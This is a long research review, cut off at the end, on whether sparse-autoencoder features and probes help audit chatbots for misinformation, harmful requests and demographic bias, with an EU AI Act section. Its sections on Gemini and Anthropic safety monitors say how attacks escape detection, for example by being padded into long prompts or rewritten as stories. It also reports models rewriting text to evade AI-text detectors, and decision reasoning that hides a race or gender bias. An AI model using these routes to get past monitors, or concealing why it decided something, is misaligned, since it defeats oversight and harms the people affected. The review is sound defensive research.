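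Steerling was also a poor subject for the test. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases, so it barely distinguished them even before any edits. The version available at the time was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its baseline replies also involved random sampling, so many verdicts might have changed on a second run without any edits. Comparing two unedited runs would have shown how many.

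### What Guide Labs' own result shows

Guide Labs reports a much better result in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The company gave Steerling prompts about weapons, self-harm, manipulation and similar subjects, and the unedited model gave harmful replies to 80% of them. Editing the concepts reduced the rate to 29% without any further training.

The company presents this as the second stage of an audit, in which it identifies the concepts that drove a harmful reply and then suppresses them. But in the same edit, the company also copied the pattern of concept activations from the reply "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model. Copying a refusal should produce a refusal whatever caused the harmful reply, so a refusal after this edit is not good evidence that the suppressed concepts were the cause.

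The result shows that editing the concept layer can strongly change what Steerling writes, which readers of the triage study might have doubted. But it doesn't establish that the company correctly identified the causes of the harmful replies, because the post gives no separate figure for suppression alone and no comparison with random concepts. The post also compares Steerling with a version of Llama fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples, but differences between the two models could account for part of the gap.

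A later demonstration, in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), has a similar weakness. It uses a chatbot built on an instruction-tuned Steerling. The chatbot described a computer scientist as a man until Plant and Guo suppressed a concept named "Person-Role Nouns", which made the text gender-neutral. They write that this gives users more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But the edit changed the wording of one description, which doesn't establish whether changing a demographic feature would alter a hiring decision.

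Guide Labs could test whether the concepts its audit identified caused the harmful replies. It would suppress only those concepts, then compare the results with suppressing equally active random concepts on the same prompts. If the identified concepts matter, suppressing them should prevent many more harmful replies than suppressing the random ones. The company should also run both edits on harmless prompts, such as a question about storing fireworks safely, because a model that refuses everything would give no harmful replies.

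## Do features detect bad content better than simpler methods?

A feature can help find false answers even if it doesn't cause them. Suppose an auditor only wants to know which of the clinic's 10,000 chatbot answers a doctor should read first. Any detector that ranks the answers well will do, so labelled features have to compete with methods that may be cheaper, easier to run or more accurate.

### Four detectors for the same answers

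The auditor could monitor one labelled feature, such as "medical misinformation", or train a classifier on many SAE features. A linear probe on the raw activations would not need an SAE. The auditor could also skip the activations and ask a language model to check each answer for false medical claims.

| Detector | What the auditor needs | Access | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled feature | An SAE, and graded answers to set the threshold | Activations | Almost nothing |
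| Classifier on many features | An SAE, and graded answers for training | Activations | Very little |
| Linear probe | Graded answers for training | Activations | Almost nothing |
| Language model as reader | Written instructions, and graded answers to check its work | Text only | A run of a second model for every answer |

A linear probe takes far less computation to run than a separate model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, or about 21,000 times as many.

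For misinformation, though, a reader with web search can check the answer against a medical source and catch falsehoods that the chatbot has learned as fact.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token. They trained classifiers on the raw activations using five standard methods, including logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

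The researchers tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. When training data were plentiful and balanced, an SAE classifier was the best option on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a method does well on the validation data partly by luck.

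The researchers expected features to help more when the data were poor, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They cut the training sets to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE features did not improve the average result under any of these conditions.

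Features also generally did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test texts differed from the training texts. The eight tests of this involved changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

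Even a feature that worked well could be hard to find by its label. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Using only the last token may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used each feature's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAEs beat the last-token probes on 20% of them, up from 2%. But when they also let the raw-activation probe use the whole text and learn which tokens to emphasise, SAEs won on only 9%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

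The researchers compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test that is closer to a safety audit. They built detectors to recognise when a user intended harm, even if a jailbreak disguised the request. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including jailbreaks not in the training data. Some test prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocent with the text, such as suggest synonyms for its key words. A detector that relied only on dangerous words would wrongly flag these prompts.

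A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on prompts outside its training set. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fully separate even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 features could separate the training prompts but did clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of this gap.

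This surprised the researchers, who had expected a few meaningful features to be more reliable on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE may have failed to learn some of the relevant concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even though a linear probe can detect it. SAEs can also have features for accidental patterns in the data, so a classifier that uses features can still rely on those patterns.

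The features did help the team find such a pattern. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's success.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar success using features to find problems in datasets. A feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Another feature led them to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models differed from 25% of its labels. But they found the same problems with ordinary probes. An auditor can run a probe on general text and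 read the highest-scoring tokens, which is a useful check on any detector trained on a clinic's graded answers.

After these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, it announced a broader shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely, it would work on practical problems where it could measure progress. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but it recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

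### Is an audit for misinformation detection or discovery?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same distinction to defend SAEs. They argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance and tries to detect it or steer with it. One such result comes from a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, in which logistic regression and asking a language model both detected the concepts better than an SAE did.

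According to Peng and colleagues, SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. In one study, researchers used SAE features to find out what makes people click on news headlines. They selected the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model label them to produce hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from methods without an SAE, such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

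Unreliable features do less damage when the auditor uses them only to get ideas about what to check. Suppose a feature labelled "home remedies" is more active on the clinic's false answers but misses half of the answers that mention home remedies. It would be a poor detector, but the auditor can test the idea without it. A language model can find every answer that mentions a home remedy, and doctors can then check whether those answers are false more often than others.

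An audit for misinformation can be detection or discovery, depending on the auditor's question. Finding the answers that say vitamin D cures measles is detection, because the auditor already knows the concept and should use a probe or a reader. Finding what the chatbot's false answers have in common is discovery. Finding all the false answers may require both, because they can include invented cures, wrong doses and outdated advice, and a detector trained on the mistakes that doctors have already found may miss other kinds.

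A thorough audit would therefore use both. For example, doctors might grade 500 answers and find 40 false ones. The auditor might then notice that a feature labelled "rashes in infants" is more active on those 40, collect all the answers about infants' rashes, and ask the doctors to grade a sample. If 12% of the sample is false, compared with 2% of other answers, the clinic has found a weakness and can build a detector for it.

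This method can still miss a type of error if the doctors fail to recognise it, because the comparison will then count those answers as sound. It can also miss an error if the SAE lacks the relevant feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data where the true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance in the data.

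### Lies and machine-written text

Two studies from 2026 report some success with features as detectors. The first is the comparison by Moustafa and colleagues, which found features and raw activations about equally poor at detecting lies. The researchers say that features did help in some cases where the model lied in a harmful context. In one such test, the model gave a wrong answer to a question about biological or cyber weapons after showing elsewhere that it knew the right one. In another, it denied having dangerous knowledge that it had.

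The reported scores barely support this exception. Switching from raw activations to features raised AUROC by at most 0.01 in these two tests and lowered it by up to 0.06. One detector's sensitivity rose from 20% to 36%, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was probably just flagging more answers, both true and false. The largest gain was in a different test, where the simplest kind of probe improved from 0.53 to 0.63, still below the 0.67 that logistic regression reached on raw activations.

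The second study had clearer success with a different task, recognising text written by AI. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier on features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B. They kept only features whose labels predicted their activations with a correlation of at least 0.7. They compared this classifier with a version of Gemma they had fine-tuned for the same task. The table gives each detector's sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

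| Detector | Text like the training data | New test data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 99% | 53% |
| Features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 97% | 49% |
| Features of the original Gemma, standard SAEs | 76% | 61% |
| Features of the original Gemma, SAEs adapted to the task | 81% | 89% |

The adapted SAEs did far better than the fine-tuned model on new data. But features of the fine-tuned model did no better than the model itself, so much of the gain may come from using the original Gemma's activations. The main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on those activations, which might have done as well. Removing poorly labelled features also lowered the standard SAEs' sensitivity on new data, which had been 82%.

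The labels do make it easier for someone accused of using AI to see the detector's evidence and dispute it. In a version trained on academic peer reviews, one of the strongest signs of AI writing was the word "thorough", which activated a feature in about 80,000 AI-written reviews and 10,000 human ones. The labels also help people evade detection. When the researchers gave Gemini the list of active features and three rounds of rewriting, it got 60–100% of AI texts past the detectors. A general request to make the text sound more human worked at most 8.7% of the time.

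False medical claims don't necessarily share surface patterns the way AI writing often does. Answer A, the false claim about vitamin D, could use the same words and formatting as a correct answer about another treatment.

### The probes that developers use

Google and Anthropic have developed activation monitors for their commercial models, and the systems they describe use trained probes instead of labelled SAE features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The error rates below come from the paper's test sets, not live traffic.

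| Type of prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader | Best-tested probe design | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests (false alarms) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions (false alarms) | 14% | 7% | 11% |
| Plain attack requests (missed) | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts (missed) | 6% | 3% | 99% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories (missed) | 21% | 42% | 48% |

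The middle column shows the design the researchers selected for further experiments. The simple linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averaged its score over all the tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, in a prompt with 900,000 other tokens that score −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. Taking the maximum score avoids this problem, but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to set off a false alarm. One probe that used maximums flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

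The selected design scores every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. In outline, the score is

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight that the probe has learned to give it. One stray token is less likely to set off the alarm, and a short attack no longer disappears in the average. This design flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

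Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts on which the probe was uncertain. This combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also has two stages. A linear probe checks every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so roughly one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the classifier ended in a flag. The probe would raise far too many false alarms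 by itself, but here a false alarm only leads to a check by the classifier.

The researchers don't say how many of the flagged queries were harmful or how many harmful ones the system missed, so the 0.05% is not an error rate. Testers also spent about 1,700 hours trying to break through the system and found one serious weakness. In earlier tests, combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes. This is good evidence that using activations can improve on reading the text alone, even without labelled features.

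A clinic could copy this arrangement, but its reader would never see the false answers that the probe missed. A probe with a sensitivity of 71%, like the stronger hallucination probe on medical details, would miss 29 of every 100 false answers. Large developers accept some misses at the first stage because having a second model read everything would be expensive. The clinic has only 10,000 answers, or about 2 million tokens at 200 tokens each, so it can afford to have a language model read them all and use a probe as a second check.

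## Can features reveal bias that the answers hide?

The clinic can afford to have a language model read all 10,000 answers, but this works less well for bias than for false claims. A rejection letter can be polite and well reasoned even if the model would have invited the same applicant under another name. Some auditors hope to find bias that a single answer doesn't show by checking the model's activations for a feature that represents the applicant's gender or race.

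### Representing a group and using it

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen CVs. An auditor submits the same CV twice, once under the name Emily and once under Ryan, and finds a feature labelled "gender of a person" active both times. This doesn't show that the hiring decision depends on gender, because any model that uses "she" and "he" correctly has to represent gender somehow.

An auditor can test in two ways whether a model's decision to interview a candidate depends on gender. The first is to change only the name on the CV. If the model invites Emily and rejects Ryan, the name made the difference. The second is to keep the name and ablate the gender feature. If this changes the decision, and ablating random features rarely does, the model was using the gender feature.

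| | Swapping the name changes the decision | Swapping the name changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender feature active | The model uses the name, perhaps through this feature | The model represents gender but shows no sign of using it here |
| Gender feature inactive | The model uses the name in a way the feature misses | No sign of either |

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) notes the same limitation in probes for gender. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found that Mistral-7B represented demographic groups but made little use of them when predicting people's answers to opinion surveys. Robbani could read demographic attributes from the model's activations, but swapping a respondent's entire identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

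Removing names from CVs doesn't remove all signs of ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised CVs for jobs in Singapore by changing details such as languages and hobbies. Models inferred ethnicity from the languages and gender from the hobbies and activities, and they favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

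### A hiring bias that simple tests missed

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models IT CVs under names that signalled different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the researchers averaged the results over the four.

With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting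 the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The gap disappeared in the commercial models when they reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. This may be because yes-or-no answers hide small differences. Suppose a model's score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by 2.3 for Emily and 2.0 for Ryan, so both get an interview. If a stricter instruction lowers both margins by 2.1, only Emily gets one.

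The models' written reasoning gave no hint of the bias. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers examined 63 CVs on which the decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the reasoning mentioned either. The bias showed only when the researchers compared answers across names, which didn't require features. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this kind of comparison. A language model suggests possible biases, and the system edits the inputs and tests whether the decisions change. The system found known biases about race and gender, and new ones about fluency in Spanish and formal writing.

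Results also vary with the model and the question. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points. None of the newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Most favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

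Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that all five models they asked to estimate salaries gave higher average figures for men, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Even so, an auditor who tests only interview decisions could miss a bias in pay.

*PopResume* (2026) points out that swapping names can reveal a gap in a model's answers but not how the gap arises. Looking inside the model could help explain that.

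### Removing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias from the four open models by editing their activations. They averaged the activations for each group on a separate set of invented prompts, and took the direction $u$ from one group's average to the other's. While the model screened CVs, they moved every activation $v$ to a neutral point along that direction:

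$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along it. If the average is 3 for women and 1 for men, $b$ is 2. If an activation from Emily's CV has a value of 3.4 and one from Ryan's has a value of 0.9, both values become 2, and everything at right angles to $u$ stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only sign of race on a CV was a college, such as the historically Black Howard University or the mostly white Georgetown. However, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

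This is good evidence that the models were using these directions, because the directions came from unrelated text and, where there had been no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. But it isn't evidence for using labelled features to find bias. Karvonen and Marks built their directions from examples sorted by race and gender, as one would for a probe, and they already knew about the bias from the interview rates.

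### Equal mortgage decisions, unequal activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for bias in a model whose decisions seemed fair. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names, and its confidence in the decisions didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

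The activations did differ between Black and white applicants. The researchers subtracted the average activation for white applicants from the average for Black applicants, which gave a direction much like those in the hiring study. They then added this difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the activations for 32 approved applications with white names, changing one layer at a time. At the highest strength, changing any layer from 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Subtracting the difference for Black applicants had much less effect.

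The researchers conclude that the model has a hidden bias and suppresses it. However, the natural difference was only about 1% of the size of an activation. They multiplied it by 40, a far stronger push than any name would give, so the result shows only how the model can be made to behave. As a control, they steered with differences between names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. A direction unrelated to race but of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

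Their experiment with prompts is more persuasive. They had another model write instructions that would widen the racial gap without asking for discrimination. The most effective prompt led Gemma to approve 37.6% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, but it explicitly told the model to consider names. A prompt about "professional pedigree" that didn't mention names still produced a gap, with approval rates of 15.6% for white applicants and 7.8% for Black applicants. Another prompt that didn't mention names produced almost no gap. The model can therefore discriminate under instructions that a careless lender might write, and an auditor can discover this by testing more prompts.

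Tripathy and Buckmann searched SAE dictionaries at four layers for the features whose activation differed most by race, but none of the top features had anything to do with race. Information about race may be spread across many features, or dictionaries of about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. They warn that audits based on SAE features "may offer a false sense of security".

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) also found information about race spread across many neurons in three other models. Altering selected neurons changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place.

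*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also reports that a user's race and gender affect models' internal estimates of the user's expertise, though these effects don't appear in the models' behaviour. It concludes that tests of behaviour underestimate bias. But the internal differences shrank when the prompt gave the user's profession, so they may matter little when the model has relevant information about the user.

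### Race features in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through two small Gemma 2 models and looked for the SAE features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. In both models, the best predictor was a feature for references to African Americans. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, yet this feature alone had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

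The feature responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Someone reading only the models' answers might never have discovered these associations. The label mentioned only ethnicity, so finding them required reading the passages that activated the feature.

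Other labels were misleading in medical settings. For example, a feature that Neuronpedia labels "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on mentions of heart-valve replacements, so the researchers had to relabel the features using clinical text.

The researchers then asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature for Black patients increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising features for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. These results show that the association can affect an answer, but they don't measure how often the models would judge real patients this way, because the researchers had picked the steering strength partly for producing many "yes" answers.

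Ablation worked well on the simple task of inventing a case history for a given condition. The table shows the share of the invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Race feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The right share depends on how common each condition is in each group, so a lower share isn't automatically more accurate. But the original figures were clearly exaggerated, and ablation reduced them more than the instruction did.

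On more realistic tasks, ablation barely worked. Ahsan and Wallace inserted "African-American" or "white" into the same patient's notes and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also gave it descriptions of patients in pain and asked whether to give medication. In all five tests, the patient's race significantly changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no". The largest difference, for fibroids, was 0.51 in the model's raw scores, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.7.

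Ablating nine race-related features lowered this difference only to about 0.46. A similar edit reduced the difference for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03, and the other three tests showed no improvement. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the difference in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine.

The models were using race, but mainly through something other than the features whose labels mention it. An auditor who blamed an active race feature for an unequal answer would therefore have been mostly wrong. The researchers suggest that in complex cases race is entangled with medical concepts, which would make it hard to remove without damaging the model's medical judgement.

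### Anthropic's early test of bias features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported mixed results from steering Claude 3 Sonnet. The company chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, steered each at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured the effect on multiple-choice tests. The model's general knowledge scores changed little at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

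Some features had the expected effect. Raising the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%.

Some features did not affect the model's answers in the way their labels suggested. Increasing the steering strength of "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10%, although an auditor might have expected awareness of bias to reduce it. Anthropic explained that the automatic labels describe a feature's topic but not the direction of its effect on the model. The same feature also raised the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

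These surprises fit Arad and colleagues' later finding that features that are good at detection are rarely good for steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found side effects. Steering a small model towards refusing harmful requests made it refuse more safe ones and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

Much of the later work on bias uses directions built from contrasting examples, as in the hiring study, instead of labelled features. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) tried 50 sets of examples for each type of bias and found that combining several directions worked better than using one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used steering to reduce six models' bias against the dialect. Steering lowered one measure by 7–21%, compared with 3–10% for a light form of fine-tuning, but the steered models still often chose standard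 English.

SAE features had one well-known success in 2024, when Marks and colleagues removed gender features from a classifier trained on biased biographies and made it less biased. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this test was too simple, because features for particular words were enough to pass it.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Wu and Che, whose shared feature dictionary covers four reference models, propose a way to trace a gap in a new model's answers to particular features. Suppose the new model refuses requests that mention one religion more often than identical requests that mention another. The auditor would take these steps:

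1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the religion, and measure the gap in refusals.
2. Run the prompts through the reference models and list the shared features that are active.
3. Check how much each of those features contributes to rebuilding the new model's own activations.
4. Ablate or steer the likely features, and see whether the gap shrinks while unrelated answers stay the same.

The second step is the reason for their rule that a feature active on the prompt isn't yet evidence about the audited model. The feature values come entirely from the reference models, so a feature for a religion can be active because Llama and Gemma represent that religion, whatever the audited model does with it.

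Wu and Che have not reported results for this procedure on demographic groups. They suggest, as a possible extension, training a model to refuse one group more often and checking whether the audit finds the cause.

Their only result on bias comes from comparing Qwen2.5-7B's writing on political topics with its writing on neutral ones. The separate SAE, which captures what the shared dictionary misses, contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. On prompts chosen for the test, Qwen refused every politically sensitive request in one set and framed every social issue in another around law and order. Suppressing the features reduced the refusal rate to 64% and the rate of law-and-order framing to 42%.

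This suggests that the features help produce the behaviour, but the behaviour appeared in every answer, so it wasn't hidden. The researchers checked for side effects only on mathematics, code, recipes and weather, so the edit could have disrupted political writing in general. The result also depends on a comparison with four models trained in the West. Wu and Che acknowledge that the same features might not stand out if the reference group included models more like Qwen.

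### Unequal treatment without a group feature, and the reverse

A model can treat groups differently without representing them. Suppose the employer's model rejects half of the CVs with a two-year gap in employment and none of the others. If 30% of the women's CVs and 10% of the men's have such a gap, it rejects 15% of the women and 5% of the men, and it can do this with no gender feature active. Changing the name on a CV from Emily to Ryan doesn't reveal the problem either, because the gap stays on the CV. The auditor would have to compare rejection rates for men and women across many real applicants and then ask whether the gap matters for the job, which the law has its own tests for.

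Some uses of a group attribute are legitimate. In the United States, the recommended starting dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem is 5 mg for women and 5 or 10 mg for men, so a clinic's chatbot should take a patient's sex into account when asked about the dose. If the clinic ablated the sex feature to make the chatbot fairer, the chatbot might suggest 10 mg to a woman.

Ahsan and Wallace want to remove the influence of race only where it is irrelevant to the task, because making every clinical prediction the same across races could mean ignoring medically relevant differences. An auditor of the clinic's chatbot could make the same distinction by writing two sets of matched questions with a doctor's help. The patient's sex should affect the advice in the first set, which could include questions about zolpidem, but not in the second, which could include questions about treating a sprained ankle.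 The sex feature may well be active in both sets, so the auditor has to judge the chatbot by whether its advice changes with the patient's sex in the first set and stays the same in the second.

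## Would a feature report show that a model complies with the rules?

Suppose a regulator asks the clinic to show that its chatbot follows the rules, and the clinic sends a feature report. The report lists the warning features the clinic monitored in 10,000 answers, the threshold for each and how often each was active. Whether this is good evidence depends first on the kind of rule.

### Output, effects and process

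| Kind of rule | Example | What settles whether the model complied | What activations could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Never recommend a dose | The text of each answer | Which answers to read first, and clues to why a breach happened |
| Effects on people | Do not discriminate | Decisions compared across groups | Ideas about which comparisons to make |
| Process | Monitor the system and keep records | Logs and documents | A record of some of the monitoring |

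When a rule is about output, the text determines whether the model complied. If the chatbot writes "I can't recommend a dose", it has obeyed the clinic's rule even if a feature labelled "dosage advice" was active.

The report is more relevant to a rule about process, because it documents that the clinic monitored something. But the clinic could produce much the same report using a feature that misses 95% of false answers, and a regulator who checks only that monitoring took place would accept it.

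### What the EU AI Act requires

Many of the most demanding duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers don't have to meet the main ones yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes hiring and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices. The clinic's chatbot would belong to the second group if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

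Three articles matter most for a feature report. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could put health or fundamental rights at risk and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output".

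Of the three articles, *Article 14*, on human oversight, comes closest to mentioning interpretability research. The European Commission's text requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". A display of active features could be such a tool, but it would have to help people interpret the output correctly, and a mislabelled feature would lead them to misinterpret it. The article also requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. A definite label such as "medical misinformation" could encourage this.

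The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. For the clinic's chatbot, a suitable figure might be the share of answers that doctors judged correct. A feature's AUROC measures the accuracy of the alarm, so it can't replace that figure.

None of these articles mentions or excludes activations or features. A provider could include a feature report among its supporting documents, but would still need the accuracy figures and the instructions.

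### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

The starting date is less clear than for the other articles. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. The July amendment left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people may be unable to rely on the right until December 2027.

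A list of features would make a poor explanation. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that a feature labelled "numbers and numerical data" was active. That gives the applicant nothing to dispute. If the bank said the model had treated their debts as 60% of their income, they could reply that the true figure is 40%. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Even a more readable feature label might not allow that. Ahsan and Wallace's study of clinical notes found that removing race features barely reduced the effect of race on a model's answers, so a label can point to the wrong reason.

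The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already contains a similar right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 may add little in practice because of this overlap and because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that these were still under negotiation.

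The European Union's July amendment makes it easier to test for discrimination by comparing decisions. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extended this permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. An employer could therefore compare rejection rates across ethnic groups instead of searching for an "ethnicity" feature. An auditor who records a feature that reveals applicants' ethnicity may also be creating sensitive data, and would need to check that the same safeguards are in place.

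### Medical devices and banks in the United States

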